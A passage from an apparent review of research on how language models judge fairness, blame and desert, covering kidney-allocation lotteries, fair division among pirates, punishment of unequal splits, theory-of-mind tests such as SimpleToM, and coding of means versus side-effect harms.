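The researchers conclude that models prefer an equal-chance procedure, because the third option's share falls clearly only when it no longer describes one. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which account for four of the nine configurations, chose the third option every time, even when it was "decline to choose". In the other five configurations, its share must have fallen from about 63% for "decide randomly" to about 26% for "decline to choose". So equal chances do seem to affect the other models' choices, while Haiku and Flash-Lite may just be avoiding a choice between the patients.

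Reasoning mode raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0% across the seven models that Hosseini and colleagues tested both ways. Two models account for nearly all of the increase. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4 Pro's choices of Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five hardly ever chose Patient A in either mode, so they had little room to change.

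Reasoning also raised the average rating of responsibility by 0.36 points for the disease and by 0.56 points for not getting the kidney, on the five-point scale. Hosseini and colleagues therefore say that reasoning widens the gap. This is accurate, but in most models the gap grew because the responsibility ratings rose while the decision stayed the same. The results are weaker evidence that thinking for longer leads models to favour a lottery.

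The researchers then replaced the kidney with a lung cancer treatment or a hip replacement, keeping smoking as the habit. Models chose the non-smoker in 16.0% of kidney cases, 11.9% of lung cases and 23.3% of hip cases. These differences were not statistically significant across models.

In the hip cases, smoking doesn't cause the patient's osteoarthritis, and models rated responsibility for the disease at only 1.75 out of 5, but smoking does make infection and poor healing after surgery more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85% of hip cases but chose at random in every kidney and lung case. For DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning, the rate rose from 33% to 73%. These two configurations account for most of the rise in the average. They seem to treat smoking as a reason to choose the non-smoker when it could affect the operation's outcome, even though the smoker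 is less to blame for needing the operation.

Finally, Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 written explanations from five models in reasoning mode. These were intermediate reasoning for the DeepSeek models and Claude Haiku, but explanations written for the reader for the two GPT models, because OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning. The models chose at random in 83% of these trials. In 279 trials, a model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random, and 97% of those explanations acknowledged the responsibility and gave a fairness reason for setting it aside.

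That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. A keyword-searching program labelled the texts, and another language model checked a sample. Almost any explanation of a random choice will contain words such as "fair" or "equal", as the researchers point out about their broadest categories. The share of texts that acknowledged responsibility was also 97%, so requiring a fairness reason as well excluded almost no texts. The prompt asked for reasoning in a way that the main experiment did not, and a written reason may not be what produced the choice. It is more informative that DeepSeek's texts sometimes raised the argument that the responsible patient should lose out and then rejected it, which suggests that at least some models connect the two questions.

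### Why models rarely flipped a coin in an earlier study

The earlier study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), found that models rarely chose to flip a coin between two patients. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the different result in the later study to how the patients differed. In the earlier study, patients differed in age, number of dependents and general health, which many people consider relevant to who should get an organ, and models used these facts to choose. In the later study, patients differed only in a past habit with no remaining medical effect.

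Wording is unlikely to explain the contrast, because models in the earlier study also seldom chose a third option saying that both patients deserved the kidney or were too similar to separate. But the two studies used different models and asked different questions, so the explanation still rests on comparing separate experiments. A direct test would give the same models pairs of patients who differ only in dependents, only in a past habit, or in both. If a model chose the parent of three over the childless patient but flipped a coin between the smoker and the non-smoker, it would clearly be ignoring past conduct in particular.

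### Equal chances and desert

Under a principle of desert, when someone has to bear a loss, it should be the person responsible for it. In the kidney story, that means giving the kidney to Patient A. Under a principle of equal treatment, both patients have the same claim to stay alive whatever they did in the past, which supports a lottery. The two principles lead to different answers because the story gives no other reason to choose between the patients. They conflict less when Patient B had no way of knowing the risk, since B would then have some excuse under most accounts of desert.

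Critics have told Chan and colleagues that doctors know too little about their patients to judge responsibility, and that refusing someone a kidney because of it punishes them without a hearing. Chan and colleagues reply that this isn't punishment. They argue that nobody thinks a smoker should go without a kidney that no one else needs, and that a doctor can give another patient priority without condemning the smoker. A supporter of equal treatment could answer that the smoker may die whether or not the refusal counts as punishment.

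Consequences don't settle the matter either. Someone who judges each act by its results will ignore the smoker's past, except as evidence about the future, but someone who judges rules by their results might favour a rule against smokers if it discouraged smoking. American rules for allocating kidneys rely mainly on biological facts and on factors such as time on the waiting list. A model that ignores smoking may therefore have learned how transplant systems work, without having any general view about what people deserve.

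Hosseini and colleagues compare the models' answers to egalitarian philosophy and to contractualism, the theory that moral rules are those nobody could reasonably reject. The answers do resemble both, but a cautious model trained to avoid discriminating between patients would give the same ones. The resemblance therefore does not show whether the answers reflect a stable value.

### Is my share acceptable?

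In the kidney stories, the model makes a judgement about other people and a single object. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model a share of several goods. The model plays one of four pirates who have found ten items of treasure. It learns how much each item is worth to it and which items it will get. The researchers compared seven models with 150 people who had answered the same questions for Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*. Each person answered ten questions in one of five treatments.

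| Treatment | Can the pirate see each of the other bundles? | Does the pirate know what the bundles are worth to the others? | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Yes | No | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Yes | No | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Keep your share or swap? |

In the swap treatments, the researchers counted a decision to keep the share as a judgement that it was fair.

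In one prompt from Treatment 2, for example, you get a jacket and a rum barrel, worth $12 and $46 to you, for a total of $58. You value the other pirates' bundles at $17, $73 and $93, and all ten items together at $241. Economists have several definitions of a fair division, and your share meets only some of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does your $58 share meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | No other bundle is worth more to you than your own | No, two are worth more |
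| Proportionality | You get at least a quarter of the total value | No, a quarter is $60.25 |
| Envy-freeness up to one good | You would not envy any bundle if you ignored one item in it | Yes, $73 falls to $25 without the silver brick, and $93 to $53 without the diamond |
| Proportionality up to one good | You would have a quarter if you added one item from another bundle | Yes, the radio would bring you to $70 |
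| Maximin share | You get at least as much as you could guarantee by dividing the items into four bundles yourself and taking the worst | Yes, the most you could guarantee is $57 |

Your maximin share is $57, because you could make bundles worth $57, $58, $60 and $66, and no other division has a better worst bundle. A division is fair under one of these criteria only if it passes that test for every pirate, using that pirate's own values. Envy-freeness is stricter than proportionality when values add up, as they do here. If your bundle is worth at least as much to you as each of the others, it must be worth at least the average, which is a quarter of the total.

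### What people and models accept

For the last three criteria, Han and colleagues chose cases in which the share failed a stricter test. The table shows the percentage of each kind of share that people and four of the models judged fair, across all treatments that included that kind.

| The share is | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81 | 97 | 82 | 94 | 100 |
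| Proportional | 66 | 64 | 58 | 53 | 47 |
| Maximin only | 46 | 19 | 42 | 10 | 1 |
| Proportional up to one good | 48 | 21 | 42 | 12 | 1 |
| Envy-free up to one good | 39 | 22 | 34 | 12 | 4 |

People and models put the criteria in much the same order, but most models made a much sharper distinction. People accepted nearly half of the shares that fell just short of a quarter, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, accepted almost none. DeepSeek-70B was the exception, staying close to the human figures. Agreement with individual people's answers ranged from 55% for DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model, so newer or larger models did not match people better.

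The treatments had different effects on different models. Han and colleagues compared acceptance of the same kinds of share when the pirate could and could not see how the rest of the treasure had been divided. People accepted 80% of shares without this information and 86% with it. Phi-4's acceptance rate rose from 36% to 69%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 33% to 19%. If all three kinds of share were equally common, a model that accepted only the proportional ones would accept 33%. When GPT-5.6 Terra could see the other pirates' shares, it apparently also rejected many proportional shares because another pirate had something better.

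People's judgements depended heavily on the question. They judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether the shares were acceptable, but only 31% when offered a swap. These answers are compatible, since a person can find a share acceptable and still prefer another. Phi-4's figure fell similarly, from 63% to 26%. GPT-5.6 Terra's fell only from 30% to 26%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%.

Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of three models, and found that the question also affected which criterion the models used. When they saw only their own bundle, the models mostly checked whether they had a quarter. When offered a swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. The researchers conclude that a model's criterion depends on what it has to decide. But the three models they analysed did not include GPT-5.6 Terra or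 Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts barely changed with the question.

This experiment cannot easily separate a strict sense of fairness from self-interest, because a pirate who cares only about treasure will also reject any share worth less than somebody else's. The swaps in Treatment 5 somewhat support the selfish reading. People made 17% of the available swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, while six of the seven models made none and Gemma 3 made 2%. Models took at least 80% of the swaps that left neither side worse off, compared with 48% for people. But telling a model that it was generous or selfish did not consistently raise or lower the shares it accepted, which is surprising if self-interest explains its standards.

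Strict standards can also be impossible to meet, because an envy-free division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist. In the simplest case, a single kidney, the patient who misses out will envy the one who gets it, so neither choice is envy-free or proportional. But both choices pass all three of the weaker tests. The patient without the kidney would have nothing to envy if that one item were ignored, and would have more than half the total value if it were added to their share. They also couldn't guarantee themselves anything by dividing the goods into two bundles, since one bundle would be empty. A lottery at least gives each patient an equal chance, which may be part of why a model with strict standards would favour one.

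### Punishing an unequal split

The pirates have no history that would make one of them deserve more. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adds such a history by letting an observer punish somebody for dividing money unfairly. Two players earn 30 points together, and one proposes how to split them. The proposals range from 15 points each to 20 for the proposer and 10 for the partner. The observer has 10 points and can pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero. The partner's earnings do not change.

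The researchers tested 1,017 people and four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model 1,017 times, each time with a description of one of the participants. Each participant and each model run made 60 decisions, covering six splits at ten costs.

People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more often at a 16:14 split than at 15:15, but their rate then stayed about the same up to 20:10. Overall, the odds of punishment were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. Cost generally had less effect on models than on people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it was more expensive. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more than DeepSeek-V3 did.

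The models already punished a 16:14 split almost every time, so the rate could hardly rise any further. They may have judged a 20:10 split to be worse, but they could only choose whether to punish. Letting the observer choose the size of the fine would show whether the models can tell a small offence from a large one.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate their feelings before and after each decision. In a second experiment, people and models punished more often when they had to report their emotions, and every model except o3-mini showed a larger increase than people did. Reporting emotions also led to more punishment of slightly unequal splits and made cost matter less. Some of the models' apparent strictness in the main experiment therefore comes from being asked to rate their emotions.

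Under both equal treatment and desert, the proposer should have offered half, because the two players earned the points together. The two principles conflict over whether to punish a proposer who offered less. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves the proposer with 0 points and the other player with 14, which widens the gap from 2 points to 14 and gives anyone who wants equal outcomes a reason not to punish. People who think wrongdoers deserve to lose something have a reason to punish, although many of them would want the loss to be in proportion to the offence.

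The models in this experiment acted on a past offence, while most models in the kidney study disregarded a past habit. These were different models, so no single model was necessarily inconsistent. The cases also differ in who was harmed, since the proposer took points from a partner, while the smoker mainly harmed themselves. Both responses would be consistent with the view that people deserve to lose out for wronging others but not for being careless with their own health.

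### Is it unfair to use group statistics?

A person's reasoning can also be judged fair or unfair. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. "Person X" then says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was, from 1 to 7. In other versions, the two people had carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. The human ratings come from *People make the same Bayesian judgment they criticize in others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2019).

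| Occupation | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.28 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Butcher | 3.48 | 2.85 | 1.06 |
| Firefighter | 3.54 | 2.50 | 2.39 |
| Construction worker | 3.82 | 3.58 | 1.54 |

These are averages of the four ratings, so they mix fairness with accuracy. People were much harsher about the doctor than about the other occupations. The difference between the doctor and the construction worker was 1.5 points for people and 1.8 for GPT-4o, but only 0.5 for Claude, which gave nearly everything a very low rating.

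Vitali and Banaji call the result hypocrisy because the models used similar statistics themselves. In their main experiment, each model first considered a man and a woman who worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The models estimated that the man was more likely to be the pilot, and updated their estimates sensibly when they learned that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Later in the same conversation, they condemned Person X. Claude gave the statement the lowest possible rating for both fairness and justice every time.

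But the charge doesn't quite fit the surgery story. When the researchers asked how many nurses perform surgery, the models answered 0% in at least 99% of trials. If only doctors perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, regardless of what share of doctors are men. Person X is then wrong, and a model can say so without contradicting its use of statistics about pilots. Person X has a point only if some people who perform surgery are not doctors, because sex then still gives a little information about who is a doctor.

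The firefighter story is a better example of inconsistency. In 61% of trials, Claude itself said that the man was more likely to be a firefighter. But it rated Person X below the midpoint in nearly all trials, so it must often have condemned a statement it had just agreed with.

Equal treatment and desert support the same judgement in these stories. The woman has done exactly what the man has done, so she has the same claim to be recognised as a surgeon or a firefighter. Both principles can conflict with accuracy if the statistics are still somewhat informative. A reader may think Person X's statement is both true and unfair to the woman, which makes an average of the accuracy and fairness ratings hard to interpret.

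Vitali and Banaji also tested whether the ratings affected how the models shared money, by telling them to imagine having up to 30 cents to share with Person X. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents to one who thought the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave almost the same amount to each, 14 and 15 cents, although it had also rated the first statement harshly. People gave less to the Person X who favoured the man, so Claude behaved more like them than GPT-4o did on this measure.

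## Whether models use what a character knows and notice what is missing

A model can excuse people for not knowing something only if it works out that they did not know it and lets this affect its verdict. In the kidney study, Chan and colleagues made the first step easy by stating in every story what the patients knew, but accounts of real events often leave readers to infer this. Psychologists call the ability to infer what other people know, believe and want "theory of mind". Tests of this ability show that a language model can correctly identify what someone knows and still judge them as if they knew everything in the story.

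### A can of mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested models on two-sentence stories about people who lack an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Readers have to work out for themselves that Mary can't see into the can. Models then answered three questions, each with two options:

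- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The questions ask the model to infer what Mary knows, predict what she will do and judge what she did. The correct answers are that she is unaware, that she will pay and that paying was reasonable.

Language models wrote 3,600 such stories about ten kinds of situation, such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws. The researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers found valid. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models, some of which the researchers added in a later revision.

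| Model | Released | Inferring awareness | Predicting the action | Judging the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 2024 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o called the action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, although it recognised in nearly all of them that the person was unlikely to know. Guessing would give a score of 50%, so its score of 15% is not a sign of confusion. If a friend ate Mary's crisps and fell ill, a model that judges this way would presumably blame Mary about as much as it would blame someone who had seen the mould.

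Alternatively, the models may have taken "reasonable" to mean "a good idea, given the facts", and buying mouldy crisps is not a good idea. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the question on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none scored above 30% with any wording. This makes it less likely that one phrase caused the low scores, but the models may have misread all the wordings in the same way.

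The high scores for inferring awareness also deserve some caution. Nobody in these stories knows the hidden fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. For the same reason, SimpleToM can't measure a condition shift. Researchers would also need a version in which Mary knows about the mould, so they could check whether the model judges her more harshly.

### Newer models and longer thinking

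GPT-5 can predict what a character with a false belief will do, yet fail to allow for what a character doesn't know when it judges their action. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested where models expected a character with a false belief to look for an object. GPT-5 gave nearly 100% probability to the container that fitted the character's belief, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On SimpleToM, however, it judged the uninformed person's action unreasonable in 60% of stories.

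The gap persisted in some models from 2026. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used 297 of the SimpleToM stories and combined the scores for prediction and judgement. GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive model run at low reasoning effort, scored 87.2% on awareness and 31.0% on the combined measure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode off, scored 90.2% and 55.4%. GPT-5's equivalent combined score in the earlier test was 52.2%. Neither 2026 model is among the strongest of its generation, so the best current models may well have closed the gap.

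Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an extreme case in GPT-oss-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model scored 100% on awareness, 69.6% on prediction and 3.1% on judgement. A single solved example from a different kind of situation raised its judgement score to 42.2%, still below chance.

Saxena and colleagues also retested two small models from the original study on the same stories. Qwen2.5-7B judged the action reasonable in 23.4% of stories in Gu and colleagues' test and 74.0% in Saxena and colleagues'. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 54.6% to 26.2%. The main difference seems to be how the researchers obtained the answers. Saxena and colleagues compared how probable each model found the two options, instead of asking for a written reply. At least in these small models, then, the judgement of an uninformed person's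 action depends heavily on a technical choice unrelated to the story.

Predicting what Mary will do and judging what she did both depend on what she knew, but neither depends on the other. Gu and colleagues describe judgement as the hardest step because it requires the model to predict the action first, but this doesn't seem right, since the judgement question includes what Mary did. In Saxena and colleagues' test, a solved example from the same kind of situation raised Llama 3.1 8B's prediction score from 28.9% to 66.0% and lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model's ability to predict what uninformed people will do is therefore weak evidence that it will judge them fairly.

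More reasoning does not reliably improve performance. Gu and colleagues found that reasoning models generally judged better than the strongest models without reasoning, but raising o1's reasoning effort increased its judgement score only from 32.5% to 33.3%. The preview version of o1 had scored 59.5%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on several theory-of-mind tasks.

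One of GPT-4o's written answers suggests that this is because extra steps are useful only if one of them is about what the person knows. In the scenario, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The model had to predict whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o noted the snake, inferred that the neighbour would be worried about safety and chose animal control. Its answer did not mention whether the neighbour could see inside the toolbox.

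### Telling the model what someone knew

As a reminder, Gu and colleagues also tried first asking whether Mary was likely to be aware of the mould, then including that question and the model's own answer in the prompt for the other two questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, GPT-4o's from 15.3% to 42.2%, and Llama 3.1 405B's from 10.0% to 25.8%. Claude could evidently excuse people for not knowing, but usually didn't without the reminder. Llama still condemned about three quarters of the actions with it.

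Chung and colleagues studied why such reminders work, mainly by testing Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. On 200 questions about what an uninformed person would do next, Jev scored 65.0% without help, 80.5% when the prompt added only the question about awareness, and 88.5% when it also included Jev's own answer to that question. When the researchers replaced that answer with its opposite, which usually meant telling Jev that the person *was* likely to know, it still scored 75.5%. Much of the benefit therefore came from raising the subject of awareness. The effect may not be general, because four similar but weaker models gained less from the question or got worse.

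A sentence such as "neither patient knew" both provides a fact and draws attention to it. Models may therefore respond strongly to a lack of knowledge when it is stated but miss it when they have to infer it. Gu and colleagues describe a case in which this would matter. Alice packs carrots for her husband's lunch, the carrots turn out to be contaminated, and he dies. Here is how much three hypothetical models would blame her.

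| What the story includes about Alice's knowledge | Infers and uses it | Uses it only when told | Never uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little | A lot | A lot |
| She did not know about the contamination | Little | Little | A lot |
| She knew about the contamination | A lot | A lot | A lot |

An experiment that includes only the last two rows can't distinguish a model that infers what Alice knew from one that has to be told. The kidney study has this limitation. Its models lowered their ratings sharply for patients who had no easy way of knowing the risk, so they do use what a character knows when the story states it. But their ratings don't show that they would excuse the same patients if the story only implied their ignorance, for example by being set in 1930.

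This could also complicate comparisons between models and people. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three SimpleToM questions more consistently than models did. If people infer a character's ignorance without being told and models often do not, a model's judgements could shift more than people's when the story states what the character knew, and less when the story leaves it to be inferred.

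### How models track an outdated belief

Inferring a character's belief, the step that models do well, may not involve anything specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B and, for some analyses, Gemma-2-27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the comparison version, Alice sees Bob move the truck before she leaves.

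The researchers use "divergence detection" to mean noticing that a record of the world no longer matches the world. They wrote parallel tasks about three such records: Alice's belief, a photograph of the truck taken before it moved, and a copy of a Python list that keeps its old values when the program changes the original.

They then studied Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They recorded a head's output on one prompt, inserted it while the model processed another, and measured how much the answer changed.

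The prompts had to separate the idea "outdated" from any particular place. In one story, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper without Alice seeing, so she still thinks it is at Elm. In a second story, it moves from Juniper to Elm while she watches, so the answer is again Elm. If a head only carries the name "Elm", transferring its output from the first story to the second will not change the model's answer. If the head signals "her belief is outdated", the transfer should push the model towards Juniper, the truck's old location in the second story.

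Sahin and colleagues found heads that behaved like this, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. A largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When both the answer and the divergence changed, the sum of their separate effects predicted the combined effect on each head almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. The pattern of divergence effects across heads was similar for beliefs, photographs and code, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87.

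Similar patterns could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested whether the signal from one task worked in another. They measured how the outputs of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while the model was answering questions about beliefs. This moved the model towards the wrong answer by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size did. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a gap of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. The differences from belief stories and from code had effects of 20.9 and 15.6 logits. Reversing the change reversed the effect, and shuffling the change among the heads almost eliminated the effect.

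The signal transferred less well in the other direction. The difference taken from belief stories was 68% as effective on photographs as the difference taken from photographs, and 36% as effective on code as the difference taken from code. In another test, removing the signal from false-belief stories made the heads that retrieve the answer attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one.

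A Python list has no mind, so a mechanism that handles beliefs and lists alike can't depend on understanding minds. People seem to handle beliefs differently from other information. The right temporo-parietal junction, the brain region whose activity went with milder blame for accidents in Young and Saxe's study, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish giving the same answers as people from reaching them by the same computation. Their example is a robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot could pass the mirror test, in which animals show that they recognise themselves by touching a mark on their own forehead, without recognising itself.

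Sahin and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2024, on three simple story templates with two possible answers per question. They accept that the models may also have belief-specific circuits that the study did not find. Their account still suggests one way a model could infer that a character is ignorant but fail to use this when judging her. To predict where Alice will look, the model only has to choose between the old location and the new one. To judge her, it has to treat her outdated belief as an excuse, and the mechanism they found does not do this.

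The account also suggests that a model relying on this mechanism might excuse someone whose information is out of date more readily than someone who never had it. Alice's information was once correct, whereas a smoker who never heard about kidney failure has no earlier version to return to. This is only a guess, because Sahin and colleagues did not study moral judgements.

### Picking out what matters in a longer story

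Before a model can use a fact, it has to notice that the fact matters. Short vignettes make this easy. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that vignette writers cut nearly everything irrelevant, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and finish with a direct moral question. Readers can reasonably assume that every remaining detail is relevant. One published example, which has almost no irrelevant detail, describes a doctor called Andriy who has two patients, a young child and an elderly person, but enough medicine for only one.

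Kilov and colleagues gave six models 12 vignettes of this kind in one experiment, and 12 new ones that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language in a second. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. For each vignette, models and people listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named any further information that would be useful. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five points.

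The researchers turned the raters' choices into a score for each model relative to the human answers. A score of *β* means that raters would prefer the model's answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*)), so a score of 0 means they would prefer it half the time. For identifying relevant features, the table shows the scores that differed reliably from zero and their corresponding probabilities.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant details |
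|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No reliable difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Four models did better than people on the published vignettes, but on the new ones none did better and three did worse. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighing the features in the new stories. No model differed reliably from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, so the models seem to struggle mainly with finding and weighing the relevant facts.

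These differences are modest, and the human standard was high because the researchers used only the best of several human answers to each story, but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers, also represented by their best answers, did no better than the other people. The models may also have seen the published vignettes in training, and the two experiments used different raters, mostly North American in one and British in the other, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to the irrelevant details. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

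Shifts in blame ratings measured with short vignettes are probably larger than they would be with longer texts. "Neither patient knew" stands out in a story of a few sentences, but in a ten-page medical history, a model might have to infer the same fact from a line about which leaflets the clinic gave out in 1998. A model that overlooked this line would give the same rating with or without it, even if it would excuse the patient when told directly that they did not know.

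### Noticing what the story leaves out

Raters thought that DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash identified missing information better than people did on the published vignettes, but that only Gemini did so on the new ones. Kilov and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training may encourage models to check what they don't know, though one model's result is weak evidence for this.

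Gemini was also among the worst at identifying relevant features in the same stories. A model can apparently ask good questions about what a story omits while overlooking relevant features it contains. The reverse might happen too, so a study that measures only one of these abilities can't show how good a model is at the other.

Everyone in this experiment had to answer a question about missing information. A model that can list missing information when asked may not look for it when asked only for a rating from 1 to 7. If it doesn't, it will fill the gaps with assumptions that affect the rating but don't appear in the results.

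This may have happened in the kidney study, where the stories about misled patients didn't say how easily the patients could have checked. Researchers could ask the models afterwards what other information would be relevant, then supply it and see whether the rating changes.

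## Harm that was intended, foreseen or avoidable

Besides what a person knew, moral judgements can depend on whether the person needed the harm to reach their goal, whether it would have happened without them, and whether they caused it or only let it happen. Language models have responded to some of these facts much as people do, most consistently to whether the harm would have happened anyway. But the results depend heavily on the stories used. In one experiment, GPT-4 did not clearly distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, while in another the same version did so consistently.

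### Sorting published dilemmas by their facts

Nie and colleagues took the stories for their 2023 study from experiments that had each varied one or a few such facts. To analyse the stories together, they coded each one for a common set of factors. They used five factors for the 62 moral stories, which asked whether an action was permissible.

| Factor | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
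| Causal role | Means: the agent needs the harm to bring about the good outcome | Side effect: the harm happens, but the good outcome does not depend on it |
| Avoidability | The harm would not have happened if the agent had done nothing | The harm would have happened anyway |
| Personal force | The agent harms the victim directly, for example with a push | The agent harms the victim indirectly, for example through a device |
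| Benefit | The agent benefits too | Only other people benefit |
| Point of intervention | The agent acts on the source of the threat, such as a hijacked plane | The agent acts on the people who would be harmed |

In one story, you are an explosives expert preparing to demolish a skyscraper. A teenager several floors below is about to accidentally set off a charge that would bring the building down on both of you and a crowd of spectators. He can't hear you, so you drop a cinder block on his head, which kills him and prevents the explosion. Nie and colleagues coded the death as a means, as involving personal force and as inevitable, since the teenager would have died in the collapse anyway. Of the people they asked, 72% said dropping the block was permissible.

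In the other 144 stories, the question was whether someone or something had caused an outcome. Two annotators coded these stories for six factors, including whether the agent was aware, and highlighted the text that supported each code. They agreed on 89% of the codes that either of them assigned.

"Aware" here means knowing that an action breaks a rule or is abnormal, rather than knowing that it will hurt someone. The researchers also did not code awareness in the moral stories, so their results can show how awareness affects judgements about who caused an outcome, but not judgements of permissibility.

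Nie and colleagues then asked older OpenAI models to do some of the coding, using extracts that people had selected. The best of these, GPT-3.5-davinci-v2, identified awareness correctly 97% of the time. It was right about causal role (whether the harm was a means or a side effect) only 58% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. If a model can't tell a means from a side effect, any difference in how it judges them probably has some other cause.

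### The average marginal component effect

To measure how much each factor mattered, the researchers calculated its average marginal component effect, or AMCE, a statistic from survey research. For avoidability, the calculation is:

AMCE = average share of "yes" answers when the harm is inevitable − average share of "yes" answers when it is avoidable

An AMCE lies between −1 and 1, and is zero when the factor makes no difference. It resembles a condition shift, but the stories it compares may differ in many other ways, whereas a condition shift compares versions of the same story. These six invented stories show why that difference matters.

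| Story | Would the harm have happened anyway? | Role of the harm | People who say "permissible" | Model says "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Side effect | 80% | Yes |
| B | Yes | Side effect | 80% | Yes |
| C | Yes | Means | 60% | No |
| D | No | Side effect | 60% | Yes |
| E | No | Means | 40% | No |
| F | No | Means | 40% | No |

For people, the average is 0.73 across the inevitable harms and 0.47 across the avoidable ones, so the AMCE is about 0.27. For the model, the averages are 0.67 and 0.33, so the AMCE is about 0.33. The model's AMCE is larger even though its judgements don't depend on avoidability: it approves of every side effect and rejects every means. Its AMCE is above zero only because more of the inevitable harms are side effects. The same imbalance inflates the human figure. If we compare D with A, or E with C, inevitability adds only 0.20 for people.

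Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the factors to stories at random, but Nie and colleagues could not do this because they used already published stories. They argue that stories taken from many papers with different aims should come close to a random mixture, but they acknowledge that their selection may have biased the estimates. The argument is weaker for the moral stories, which all came from four papers.

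### Which factors moved the models

| Factor | People are generally more accepting when | Effect on models in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
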